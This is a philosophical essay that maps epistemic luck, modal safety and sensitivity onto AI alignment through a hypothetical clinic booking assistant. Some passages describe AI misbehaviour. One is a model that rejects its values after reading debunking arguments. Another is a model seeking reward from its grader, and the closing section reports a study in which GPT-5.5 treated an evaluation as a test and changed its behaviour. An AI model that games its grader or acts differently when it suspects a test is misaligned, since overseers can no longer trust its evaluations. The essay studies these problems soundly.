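Using luck to define alignment also risks circularity. Borges argues that the only workable analysis of luck explains it in terms of knowledge, in which case we can't use luck to define knowledge. Alignment would have the same problem if we could recognize a lucky success only by first checking whether the system was aligned. The clinic example avoids this, because we can describe the link between letters and urgency without using the word "aligned".

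### Luck in getting the goal and luck in the goal's results

Whatever luck is, it matters where it enters. In 1992 Mylan Engel distinguished two places, again according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- **Evidential luck:** it is a matter of luck that the person has the evidence she does, but given that evidence, it is not a matter of luck that her belief is true.
- **Veritic luck:** given the person's evidence, it is a matter of luck that her belief is true.

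Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment, and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She had evidential luck, because she happened to be looking up just then, but she knows who the robber is. Smith's belief that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona involves veritic luck, because his evidence had nothing to do with Brown's whereabouts. Engel argues that only veritic luck is incompatible with knowledge.

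Pritchard agrees and has a modal explanation. On his account, a belief is lucky in the harmful way if the same basis could easily have led to a false belief. The teller could easily have not seen the face, but having seen it clearly, she was unlikely to get it wrong.

Hamid Vahid thinks that some evidential luck is also harmful. He uses Gilbert Harman's case of Jill, who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates have already denied it on television, and if Jill had turned on her television as she usually does, she would not have known what to believe. Vahid says she lacks knowledge because her belief could so easily have been unjustified. But the teller would also fail this test, since she could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer, and it seems clear that she does know.

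Engel's distinction applies to AI if we replace the person's evidence with the system's goal. Suppose developers train ten booking assistants on the clinic's old records, changing only the random starting numbers. Nine learn to sort by letter length and one by urgency. All ten score perfectly, and the developers pick one without knowing how it sorts.

If they pick the system that sorts by urgency, they are very lucky, since the chance was one in ten. But given that system's goal, it is not luck that it sends urgent patients to the fast list, and it will keep doing so when the clinic adopts the new form. This resembles the teller's luck. If they pick one of the other nine, its good behavior is lucky even given its goal, and will stop when the new form is adopted. Only this second kind of luck, the counterpart of veritic luck, counts against the system's alignment.

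This verdict depends on holding the goal fixed. If we hold the training method fixed instead, even the good assistant looks lucky, because the same method usually produces a bad one. Riggs similarly objected that the modal account has no principled way to choose the "relevant initial conditions". Pritchard replied that luck is a vague concept and that an account of it should not be more precise than the concept. In the AI case, the choice can depend on the question. We should hold the goal fixed when judging this assistant and the method fixed when deciding whether to train the next one in the same way.

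### Stopped clocks and fake barns

Veritic luck also comes in two forms. In the first, which Pritchard calls intervening luck, something goes wrong between the person and the fact, and a coincidence then makes the belief true. Russell's stopped clock is an example. Pritchard's own example resembles the robot dog in the park. A farmer mistakes a hairy dog for a sheep, while a real sheep stands hidden behind it.

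In environmental luck, nothing comes between the person and the fact, but the surroundings could easily have misled them. In the standard example, which Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a man named Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that almost everything in the county that looks like a barn is only a painted front. By chance, he is looking at one of the few real barns.

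Many epistemologists say that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. He would have formed the same belief in front of any of the fakes, and in some versions he has been doing so all afternoon. But his eyes are working, the light is good, and a real barn is causing his belief in the ordinary way.

Pritchard denies that Henry has knowledge, but he grants that the intuition that Henry lacks it is weaker than in the sheep case. He thinks this is because Henry's abilities contribute much more to his being right than the farmer's do to his. The intuition is weaker still if nobody has built any fakes but somebody easily could have.

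Philosophers who define knowledge as success due to ability can therefore say that people in this last situation do know. Pritchard replies that these philosophers must then count a belief as knowledge even though it could very easily have been false. In his example, from Christoph Kelp, a demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8:22 when Chris comes downstairs, and is ready to tamper with the clock to make sure he does. Chris happens to come down at 8:22, so the demon does nothing and Chris reads the time from an accurate clock. Pritchard thinks this is no better than reading a stopped clock, since the clock would have shown 8:22 whenever Chris came down.

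People without philosophical training are more willing to say that Henry knows. In *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues found that members of the public attribute knowledge in such cases, though less readily than in unproblematic ones. Older participants were less likely to do so. These findings weaken any argument that relies on everybody finding it obvious that Henry doesn't know, though they don't settle whether he does.

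In what it relies on, the assistant in the clinic example is closer to the person looking at the clock than to Henry. Henry is looking at the very thing his belief is about, while the assistant is looking at letters, even though urgency is what makes a placement good. The person looking at the clock also relies on something other than the time itself. The example can look like environmental luck at first because the assistant reads the letters correctly and happens to work at a clinic where its rule succeeds.

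This case might be more like a woman who tells the time by when her neighbor opens his shutters. She does well for as long as he keeps to his routine. The stopped clock is also an imperfect comparison, since it has no connection with the time, whereas letters at this clinic are longer because the patients are more urgent.

A true counterpart of the barn case would be a system that has the intended goal but works in surroundings that could easily mislead it. Suppose an assistant sorts patients by urgency, relying on the grades doctors give them. At most clinics in the region, doctors have started exaggerating the grades to get their patients seen sooner, but this assistant happens to work at one of the few honest clinics. It places patients well, but could easily have been at a clinic where it placed them badly. Its mistakes there would come from false information, and it would correct them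 if given the true grades. The assistant that sorts by letter length would ignore the true grades, because they don't change the length of a letter.

On a motivational definition of alignment, which is based on what a system is aiming at, the assistant at the honest clinic is aligned despite its environmental luck. On a behavioral definition that covers the neighboring clinics, neither it nor the letter-sorter is aligned. To fix this, the clinic assistant needs better information, while the letter-sorter needs a different goal.

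### Luck in where values come from

The origin of a goal can also involve luck. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge human values by pointing to how people acquired them. It begins with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still happen to be true, but it is no longer justified, because the pill would have produced it whether or not baobabs are native there.

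An evolutionary debunking argument has the same structure. Its premises are that natural selection significantly shaped our values and that it does not track moral truth, and its conclusion is that our values are unjustified. Sharon Street, for example, argues that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values they passed on were correct.

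Such arguments are very controversial. Some critics object that similar reasoning would undermine many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. Others avoid the conclusion by holding that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as the facts of etiquette do, so that evolution shaped the facts along with the attitudes. Dale and Saad doubt that this view fully avoids the problem. Even if what is right is whatever people would agree on after fully informed reflection, someone may believe that wasting food is always wrong when evolution has left people with attitudes that would lead them to drop that rule on reflection. Evidence about evolution would then count against the belief.

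Many versions are also local, meaning they challenge only particular values, such as retribution or favoring one's own species. People could use their other values to correct these. On the most ambitious version, all our values are hopelessly mistaken. If that were right, nobody could even make a reasonable guess about what to align AI with. Telling the AI to follow "the true moral theory" would not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment.

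Dale and Saad distinguish the intended goal, the goal that developers specify, and the correct goal, which the people in charge may fail to intend. Lucky alignment concerns only the intended goal. A system could pursue that goal without any luck and still do wrong, if the people who set it had values with no connection to what is right. It could also do right because their unjustified values happened to be correct, but that luck would belong to the people and not to the system.

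Debunking arguments apply less easily to the goals of AI systems than to moral beliefs, at least when the standard is what the developers intended. Developers select systems for behaving as intended, whereas natural selection did not select moral beliefs for being correct. Even the assistant that sorts by letter length acquired that goal because length correlated with urgency in the records. A goal can therefore be wrong even when its origin depended substantially on the right one.

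Conversely, suppose a corrupted file accidentally leaves an assistant with exactly the goal the clinic wanted. The assistant's placements are not lucky given that goal, and it will make good ones at any clinic that gives it accurate information. The baobab belief seems similar, but it is true by luck given the pill, which is all the believer has to go on. The clinic has good reason to keep the assistant, but no reason to corrupt another file.

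The origin of a goal could still matter later, if the system can think about it. Dale and Saad point out that advanced AI systems will know that humans helped choose their values, and that humans often influence one another's values in ways that have little to do with truth. A system that takes debunking arguments seriously might therefore question any attempt to align it with human values. Its good behavior would then depend on its not having encountered, or not having accepted, such an argument.

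Dale and Saad argue that keeping such arguments away from the system is unlikely to work, because the premises are scattered throughout large datasets and a capable system might notice what was missing and infer that somebody was hiding something. Training it to accept every debunking argument would quickly leave it misaligned, and training it to accept only the good ones is difficult because philosophers don't agree on which ones are good. Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for a system to change its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it afterwards. A safe system could become dangerous by responding badly to these arguments, but teaching a dangerous system to respond well would not be enough to make it safe.

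They tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that corrupts one member would then usually lead to inaction. As a toy test, they suggest giving three differently tuned copies of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that premature death is bad, then asking them to vote on killing a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. They report no results from this test. The proposal relies on the members not making the same mistakes, and three copies of one model may well share some.

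## Modal safety: good behavior that could not easily have failed

Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock could easily have been wrong. A direct way to exclude this kind of luck, called veritic luck, is to say that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Epistemologists call this condition "safety", and the term "modal safety" distinguishes it from AI safety.

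### Three versions of the condition

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard are the condition's best-known defenders, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares their versions. Sosa's, from 1999, is a single conditional:

B(P) □→ P

Here B(P) means that S believes P, and the box-arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be true". As Sosa reads it, the formula holds if P is true in the actual world and in every close world where S believes P by the same method. The belief based on the stopped clock therefore fails this condition.

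This reading differs from David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals. For Lewis, the closest world to the actual world is the actual world itself, so the formula is true whenever S believes P and P is true. Every lucky guess would then satisfy it. Sosa follows Robert Nozick in rejecting that result.

Williamson's version is "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case." Like Sosa, he allows no errors in close worlds, but he also counts errors about other propositions. Suppose Pat believes whatever she reads on cards she pulls out of a hat. She reads on the first card that oranges are fruits, and on the second that America is a province of Australia. Her belief about oranges could not easily have been false, but her method could easily have given her a false belief about something else, so on Williamson's version she doesn't know that oranges are fruits.

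Williamson thinks that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows, so he does not offer safety as a recipe for detecting knowledge. Bogardus (2012) leaves Williamson out of his criticism in *Knowledge Under Threat* because no counterexample could refute a condition that adjusts to our verdicts.

Pritchard's later version is less strict. The belief must be true in all the very close worlds where S forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

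Lotteries show why the difference between "all" and "most" matters. Suzy believes that her ticket will lose, purely because of the odds, and she is right. Her belief is true in the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds, so it satisfies a version of safety that requires only "most". But many philosophers deny that she knows her ticket will lose before she hears the result. A version that requires "all" also implies that she doesn't know, because there is a close world in which she wins. However, nearly every claim about the future has some chance of being false. If any such chance meant that the claim was false in a close world, nobody could know that there will be an election next month.

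Pritchard responds by giving more weight to closer errors. Winning the lottery takes only a small change, whereas it would usually take a larger change to make a well-founded belief about next month false. This also explains why Suzy can learn from a reliable newspaper that she has lost, even if a misprint is more likely than a win. But Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, argues that some lottery beliefs are lucky in a way that no reasonable version of the safety condition can capture.

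All three versions concern false beliefs, so a belief can be safe even if the person could easily have failed to form it. A woman who sees a car coming can know that it is coming, even if she could easily have been watching a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car.

### An alignment version

The basic idea applies to more than beliefs, though none of these philosophers is discussing AI. *Beware of Safety* describes safety in general as giving "modal stability" to the achievement of an aim, such as avoiding injury or avoiding error. In law, Michael Pardo uses the safety condition in his work on jury verdicts, and McBride (2017), in *Safety*, offers a possible counterexample to Pardo's version.

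For alignment, we could call a system's good behavior modally safe if the same policy also behaves well in nearby situations. The intended goal sets the standard for behaving well. On a strict reading, the policy must behave well in the actual situation and in every nearby one. On a reading like Pritchard's, it must behave well in the actual situation, in all the nearest ones, and in most of the other nearby ones.

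Suppose the clinic is satisfied if its letter-sorting assistant places at least 950 of every 1,000 patients correctly. The assistant places 990 correctly while the doctors write as they do now, but would place only 500 correctly if they all used the fixed-length form. Its good behavior is therefore modally safe only if the doctors could not easily have adopted the form.

The doctors would not all have to switch. If a share *q* of referrals comes on the form, and length is no better than a coin toss for those, the number of correct placements per 1,000 is

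990 − 490*q*

This falls below 950 once *q* exceeds about 8%. If one of ten equally busy doctors starts using the form, the assistant places only 941 patients correctly. That possibility is probably much closer than the partners voting for the form, but an evaluator who asks only whether they might do so would miss it.

### How near, which policy, and how much failure

The verdict on the clinic depends on which possible worlds count as close. Overall resemblance to the actual world is a poor guide. Bogardus uses an example from the debate over Lewis's theory, the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. This seems true, even though a world in ruins is far less like ours than one in which the wire from the button failed. He recommends first asking what would have happened, then inferring which worlds are close. Similarly, changing a single setting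 in the doctors' software could shorten every letter, so a small change could produce results very different from today's.

Nearby situations can also differ from the actual one in their pasts. Suppose Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. She doesn't know that they are red if the owner could easily have put out white shoes before she arrived, because white shoes would have looked the same. An evaluator should therefore consider what the clinic could easily have done last year, as well as what it might do next.

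The verdict also depends on what counts as the same policy. Epistemologists have the same difficulty with methods, and call it the generality problem. A person standing at a desk can see that there is a pencil on it, but from far enough away she would only be guessing. If "looking" is a single method, her mistakes at a distance would prevent her from knowing about the pencil in front of her. Williamson avoids this by distinguishing methods very finely, partly by their surroundings. For example, he counts inferring from a wedding ring that someone is married as one method if the wearer reliably wears it and another if she doesn't.

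Such fine divisions would make the alignment version too easy to satisfy. If the assistant's policy were "sort by letter length where doctors write long letters about urgent patients", no situation with the new form could count against it, because the assistant would no longer be following that policy. It is better to describe the policy only by how the system responds to its inputs. This is easier for a neural network than for a person, because engineers can hold the parameters and standing instructions fixed while they change the situation. Pritchard points out that people can be mistaken about which method they are using, and that the method they actually use is the one that matters. Developers may likewise be wrong to believe that their assistant sorts by urgency, but the safety test applies to the policy it actually follows.

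A definition of safety must also settle how much failure to allow in close worlds. Williamson defends allowing none by appealing to the ordinary use of "safe". If a man is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, it follows that he is safe from being shot. This inference is valid if "safe" means that he is shot in no close world, but not if it means only that the risk is small, because small risks can add up to a large one.

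Small risks would add up for the assistant too. Suppose 100 clinics use it, and each independently has a 2% chance of adopting the form this year. An evaluator could reasonably call the risk at each clinic small, but the chance that at least one adopts the form is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Yet requiring success in every nearby situation would rule out almost any useful system, unless the standard for success allows some mistakes, as the clinic's figure of 950 does.

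These choices should also depend on how much harm a failure could do. If the assistant only books appointments, the clinic may reasonably ignore the chance that a supplier will change its units from milligrams to micrograms. If the assistant also sets drug doses, the same change could kill someone. A failure that is a thousand times worse deserves as much attention even when it is a thousandth as likely, so greater potential harm is a reason to test a wider range of situations and accept fewer failures among them.

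Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard would not let the standard for knowledge vary in this way with the interests of whoever is judging. But safety comes in degrees, just as one of three safe paths can be the safest. An evaluator could keep the same definition of modal safety and require a higher degree of it before letting a system set doses.

### Success that comes too easily

Sosa's version has a problem with necessary truths, which are true in every possible world. Suppose someone has no idea whether 42 × 17 = 714 or 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40 is right, and tosses a coin to decide which to believe. They end up believing the first, which is true. Because it is a necessary truth, the belief could not have been false, so it passes Sosa's test even though the person plainly doesn't know it.

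The usual repair is to test the method on related questions as well. Pritchard counts any false belief that the same basis would produce in close worlds, whatever it is about. The coin could easily have selected the false division, so the true belief about 42 × 17 is no longer modally safe. Williamson's version also rules out this belief, for the same reason it rules out Pat's belief about oranges.

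The problem also arises outside mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic luck describes a variation on Gettier's Ford case by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta. Smith falsely believes that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so the second half is true in every nearby world, though Smith has no evidence for it. Smith's conclusion could not easily have been false, but given his evidence it is true by luck. The article concludes that no version of modal safety can exclude all veritic luck. A defender of the wider test could reply that Smith's way of reasoning would have misled him if he had chosen a different second half, such as "Brown is in Boston."

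An AI system's success can also be modally safe only because the task is easy. Suppose the assistant moves to an emergency clinic that accepts only urgent patients, and it fills the fast list by random draw. Everyone it chooses belongs there, and it could not easily have chosen wrongly. The repair works here because the same policy would choose badly on related tasks, such as sorting patients at an ordinary clinic.

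Adding related tasks does not fix the test for a system that refuses everything, because such a system refuses those tasks too. If good behavior means only doing no harm, and refusing never counts as harm, the system behaves well in every situation, near or far. The fault is in this standard, which treats refusals as epistemologists treat missing beliefs. The clinic, by contrast, wants urgent patients to be seen early, so an assistant that books nobody fails. A test for modal safety therefore needs to count a failure to help as a failure, and to include some tasks on which refusing is wrong.

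It also needs a limit on which tasks count as related. A language model that places patients correctly may be bad at chess puzzles. If any failure by the same policy counted, on any task, no general-purpose system would be modally safe. The relevant tasks are probably those that an evaluator would expect the same goal and abilities to cover, but this again leaves room for judgment.

### Knowledge after a close call

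The cases so far suggest that modal safety is not enough for knowledge unless we define it carefully. Pritchard thinks it would not be enough even then, since a helpful demon could keep changing the facts to fit someone's beliefs. Other philosophers argue that it isn't necessary either, because people can know things they could easily have got wrong.

Juan Comesaña (2005) describes a Halloween party at Andy's house, which is hard to find. Andy has Judy stand at a crossroads and tell everyone to take the road on the left. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to Adam's house, down the road on the right. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him the party is down the left road, and it is. Comesaña says the guest knows where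 the party is, though he could easily have believed the same thing on Judy's word and been wrong.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh gave a similar case in 2004. A man pours himself a glass of water and drinks it, believing it is pure. The woman beside him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless toxin in his glass, and he would still have believed the water was pure. She did nothing, and Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows that he is drinking pure water.

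An AI system can have an equally narrow escape. Suppose the clinic has an assistant that really sorts patients by urgency. A contractor plans to retrain it overnight to favor patients from a friend's practice, but he gets a job offer that evening and drops the plan. The next morning the assistant ranks them all correctly, and it seems as well aligned as it was the day before.

This is not a counterexample to the alignment version, because retraining would have replaced the policy, and the condition concerns only the current policy. A case closer to the water case is one in which a contractor nearly falsified the urgency grades in the patients' files. In the nearby situation where the contractor did falsify them, the same policy would have placed patients badly. But nobody touched the files, and on a motivational definition of alignment, the near miss is no reason to call the assistant misaligned.

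Defenders of modal safety have several replies to the original cases. Pritchard denies that the man knows his water is pure, and he says the same of the party guest's belief. He compares both to the barn case in which nobody has built any fakes but somebody easily could have. In all three, he says, the person deserves credit for being right, but the risk of error is too high for knowledge. On this view, the assistant in the clinic would deserve credit for its good placements, but they would not be modally safe.

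Bogardus replies that the danger was already over. In his example, someone has released poisonous gas into your house, and you find your gas mask just as the gas comes under the door. You were in grave danger a moment ago, but you can now breathe safely. Likewise, the guest risked forming a false belief while he was choosing a costume. By the time he reached Judy, he didn't look like Michael, so her directions could no longer easily mislead him. The woman with the toxin had already won the lottery when the man drank. On this view, the assistant is modally safe too, because the contractor had given up his plan before the first patient arrived.

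McBride gives a similar reply about the party, but thinks it matters how the guest avoided the danger. A firm decision not to dress as Michael keeps the false belief out of close worlds. If the guest decided by tossing a coin, McBride thinks the error is still close and we become less willing to say that the guest knows. McBride is prepared to deny that the man knows his water is pure.

Williamson offers another way out by dividing methods finely. He treats drinking pure water and drinking water that someone has secretly doctored as different bases for belief, so the second case can't count against the first. But if we divided an AI's methods this finely, the assistant that sorts by letter length would count as safe as easily as the one with the right goal.

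Bogardus rejects these counterexamples, but he thinks he has a better one, in which the danger is still present. Smith has the world's most accurate clock in her office. Unknown to her, someone has left a radioactive isotope beside it. The isotope could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she walks in at 8:22, while the clock is still working, and reads the correct time. Bogardus thinks she knows the time, although she could very easily have been looking at a frozen clock. He compares her method to a bridge, which may have many virtues even if it is in serious danger of collapse.

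Pritchard could respond, as he does to the water case, that Smith reads the clock well but doesn't know the time. This disagreement is hard to settle because it rests largely on intuitions about unusual cases. The matching case for AI is easier to judge because it raises two practical questions, whether the assistant has the right goal and whether people should rely on it. Suppose the contractor has installed a program that will falsify the urgency grades at a random moment this morning, and it hasn't run yet. The assistant is still placing patients well, and for the right reason, but anyone who knew about the program would stop using the assistant until the program was gone. Modal safety is therefore more plausible as a condition for relying on a system than as a condition for its having the right goal.

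### Robustness and average accuracy

Machine-learning researchers already test for a similar-sounding property, robustness to distribution shift. Robustness means performing well on data that differ from the training data, while modal safety compares the system's actual situation with others that could easily have arisen. If developers trained an assistant on records from a hospital abroad, starting work at the clinic would itself be a large distribution shift. But once the assistant is working well there, its modal safety depends on what could easily happen at the clinic.

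A change can also be a severe test of robustness without being a nearby possibility. Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, which is a useful experiment even if nobody expects that to happen in use. But a system can withstand every shift its developers tried and still not be modally safe, if they overlooked a change that could easily happen, such as a doctor switching to new stationery.

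Average accuracy, which belongs with the reliability condition, depends on how often a system succeeds. Suppose the clinic can replace the letter-sorting assistant with one that is a little less accurate now but doesn't depend on letter length. There is a 5% chance that all the doctors will switch to the form. The correct placements per 1,000 patients are:

| Assistant | Present letters | Fixed-length form | Average, given a 5% chance of the form |
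|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by letter length | 990 | 500 | 965.5 |
| Replacement | 960 | 960 | 960 |

The letter-sorter has the better average, but if the switch is a nearby possibility, only the replacement meets the clinic's standard of 950 on a strict reading of modal safety. Someone who cares only about the expected number of correct placements should keep the letter-sorter. If a year of 500 correct placements would be a disaster for the clinic's patients, avoiding it is well worth losing an average of five or six correct placements per 1,000.

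## Sensitivity: behavior that changes when the goal changes

To test a belief for modal safety, we look at nearby worlds in which the person still holds it. Sensitivity starts from worlds in which the belief is false, and requires that the person would not hold it there. Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on this idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his definition, S knows P exactly when:

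1. P is true,
2. S believes P,
3. if P were not true, S would not believe P, and
4. if P were true, S would believe P.

Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock fails the third condition, sensitivity, because five minutes later they would have believed it was the same time. The fourth condition, adherence, requires S to go on believing P in nearby worlds where P is still true, so it excludes people who could easily have missed the truth. In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey thinks there is compelling reason to leave adherence out. Nozick's list omits justification because he suggested that any belief meeting conditions 3 and 4 is thereby justified.

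Nozick also had to specify that S uses the same method in the other worlds. In his example, a grandmother can see that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. But she would then be relying on her family's word instead of her eyes, so that world doesn't count against her knowledge.

### Why sensitivity is not modal safety

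Sosa's version of modal safety and Nozick's third condition can look like the same claim:

- **Modal safety:** B(P) □→ P
- **Sensitivity:** not-P □→ not-B(P)

Each formula comes from the other by contraposition, which means swapping the two halves and negating both. In ordinary logic, this never changes whether an "if-then" statement is true, but it can with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. Suppose yesterday was dry and the worst anyone expected was drizzle. If it had rained, it would not have rained hard. It doesn't follow that if it had rained hard, it would not have rained.

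A belief can be modally safe without being sensitive. For example, you believe that you are not a brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences. If the world is roughly as it seems, no nearby world contains such vats, so your belief could not easily have been false. But the belief is not sensitive, because you would still hold it if you were a brain in a vat.

The clinic example can show the reverse. Suppose an urgent patient's doctor writes long letters only about urgent patients. If this patient had been less urgent, the doctor would have written a short letter and the assistant would have left him off the fast list, so the placement is sensitive. But the patient could easily have been less urgent, and the doctor could easily have been off sick, leaving the letter to a colleague who writes at length about everybody. In that nearby world the assistant puts a less urgent patient on the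 fast list, so the placement is not modally safe.

### The rubbish chute

Sosa's best-known objection to sensitivity, from 1999, is that people know many things they would still believe even if those things were false. In his example, he drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He is right, and he seems to know it. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, which almost never happens.

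The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a very hard hole on the golf course at Augusta. Nobody made a hole-in-one there in the 2007 Masters. We know that the 72 players in this year's tournament won't all make a hole-in-one there in the first round, but we would still believe this even if they were all going to make one.

Some defenders of sensitivity dispute that such predictions are counterexamples. Perhaps the bag would most easily have failed to arrive because the caretaker had closed the chute, in which case Sosa would have seen the notice and not expected the bag to arrive. But whether his belief is sensitive depends on which failure could most easily have happened, and we can always write the story so that this failure is hidden from him.

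The same difficulty arises at the clinic. Suppose a patient's blood test leaves no doubt that he is urgent, so that he could have been less urgent only if the laboratory had mixed up two samples. An assistant that sorts by urgency would still have put him on the fast list in that case, because the result it saw would have been the same. His placement is therefore insensitive, even though no assistant could have had better grounds for it. Requiring sensitivity of every individual decision is too strict.

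### The red barn

Most epistemologists accept closure, the principle that if S knows P, knows that P implies Q, and competently deduces Q from this, then S knows Q. Requiring sensitivity for knowledge conflicts with this principle. Suppose someone sitting in a coffee shop believes that she is there. Her belief is sensitive, because if she were at the grocery store or in her office, she wouldn't think she was in a coffee shop. Being there implies that she is not at home in bed having a lifelike dream of a coffee shop. But her belief that she isn't having that dream is insensitive, because she would still believe it if she were. If knowledge requires sensitivity, she knows that she is in a coffee shop but doesn't know that she isn't having the dream, even if she competently deduces it.

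Nozick accepted this. He thought we know ordinary facts but don't know that the skeptic's stories are false, so a theory of knowledge should violate closure here. According to *The resilience of sensitivity*, Sosa, Saul Kripke and Timothy Williamson have raised the objection with cases where giving up closure is much harder to accept.

In Kripke's version of the fake-barn case, a driver is looking at a real red barn in an area where none of the fakes is red. If there were no red barn in front of her, she would not believe there was one, because no fake looks like a red barn. If there were no barn in front of her at all, there might well be a white fake, which she would take for a barn. So her belief that she sees a red barn is sensitive, but her belief that she sees a barn is not. It would be absurd to say that she knows it is a red barn but doesn't know it is a barn.

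Peter Murphy swapped the colors to make a similar case against the strict form of modal safety. Mary sees a real blue barn in a county where all the fakes are red. She could easily have been wrong that it is a barn, but not that it is a blue barn. Modal safety can avoid this problem if we also count errors about related propositions, as Williamson and Pritchard do. Mary's way of recognizing barns could easily have misled her about a red one, so on their versions she knows neither that it is a barn nor that it is a blue barn.

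Topey argues that sensitivity matters because it indicates that a belief responds to the part of the world that makes it true. But sensitivity and this responsiveness don't always go together. The driver's belief about the red barn happens to be sensitive, although it doesn't respond to the facts in the right way. Your belief that you don't falsely believe you have hands is insensitive, because if you did falsely believe you had hands, you wouldn't realize it. Yet it has the same grounds as your belief that you have hands, which does respond to your hands. Topey therefore proposes studying responsiveness directly instead of patching the sensitivity condition after each counterexample.

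Kripke's case has a counterpart in AI. Suppose a company wants its assistant's replies to be both honest and helpful. The assistant's drafts are often too short to be helpful but seldom false, and before sending a draft, it checks only whether the draft is full and clear. If a draft were not both honest and helpful, it would most likely be short and true, and the assistant would hold it back. But if a draft were dishonest, it would be a full, clear falsehood, and the assistant would send it. The check is therefore sensitive to the combined goal of honesty and helpfulness, but not to honesty alone.

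This pattern is absurd for knowledge, because anyone who knows that something is a red barn can work out that it is a barn, but it is possible for alignment and worth worrying about. A standard with two parts fails first at the part that fails more easily, so a test of the whole standard may never test the other part. To test for honesty, an evaluator should vary whether a reply is true while keeping it equally full and clear.

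### When the facts change and when the wishes change

Nozick's condition concerns a belief and the fact it is about. Good behavior depends both on the facts of the case and on what the people responsible want, so there are two ways to carry the condition over to AI:

- **Sensitivity to the facts:** if the facts of the case had called for different behavior, the system would have behaved differently.
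- **Sensitivity to intentions:** if the people responsible had wanted something different, and the system could have found this out, it would have behaved accordingly.

The clinic's letter-sorting assistant passes the test for facts in almost every case it gets right. If an urgent patient had been less urgent, the doctor would have written a shorter letter and the assistant would have ranked the patient lower. The possibility that the clinic will adopt a fixed-length form doesn't affect this, because in the nearest world where the patient is less urgent, the doctors still write as they do now. So sensitivity to the facts, taken strictly, does not exclude lucky alignment. The stopped clock fails this test, but the woman who tells the time by her neighbor's shutters passes it, because the shutters would have been in a different position at a different hour.

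The assistant fails the test for intentions. If the clinic decided that early appointments should go to whoever has waited longest, and put this in the assistant's instructions, the assistant would still sort by letters.

To learn whether the assistant itself is sensitive to the clinic's wishes, we have to change those wishes after training and keep the assistant's policy fixed. If the clinic had wanted to go by waiting time before it trained the assistant, it would have scored the old records differently and ended up with a different assistant. In that sense even the letter-sorter's behavior depends on what the clinic wants, but this shows only that the training responded to the clinic.

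An assistant that really sorts by urgency also fails this test, if urgency is all it cares about:

| What the assistant does | A patient is less urgent | Doctors adopt the form | The clinic now prefers the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by letter length | Moves the patient down | Sorts no better than chance | Still sorts by letters |
| Sorts by urgency | Moves the patient down | Still sorts well | Still sorts by urgency |
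| Does what the clinic wants | Moves the patient down | Still sorts well | Sorts by waiting time |

For a tool with one job, having the intended goal seems to be enough for alignment. The urgency-sorter couldn't adapt to a different policy, but it would be odd to call it misaligned today when nobody has adopted one. Sensitivity to intentions matters more for a general assistant, whose users change what they want from hour to hour.

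An assistant could also pass the test for the wrong reason if it pursues high scores from a program that rates its bookings. When the clinic changes its goal to waiting time, the clinic will presumably rewrite the scoring program too, and the assistant's behavior will change with it. To distinguish this assistant from one that serves the clinic, an experimenter has to create cases where the program's scores conflict with what the clinic wants.

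### What a model believes its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this form at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. They describe it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and, more briefly, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They don't draw on Nozick, but they define reward-seeking in similar terms. A model is reward-seeking to the degree that changing its beliefs about what its grader prefers would change its behavior. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

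When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. More varied training may not distinguish them either. A clinic could correct the letter-sorter by training it on referrals where length is a misleading sign of urgency, but a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well on any training data.

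Telling the model what the grader prefers does not work reliably, because the model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one transcript that the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. So Højmark and colleagues implanted each belief by training the model further on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described a world in which the belief was true. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

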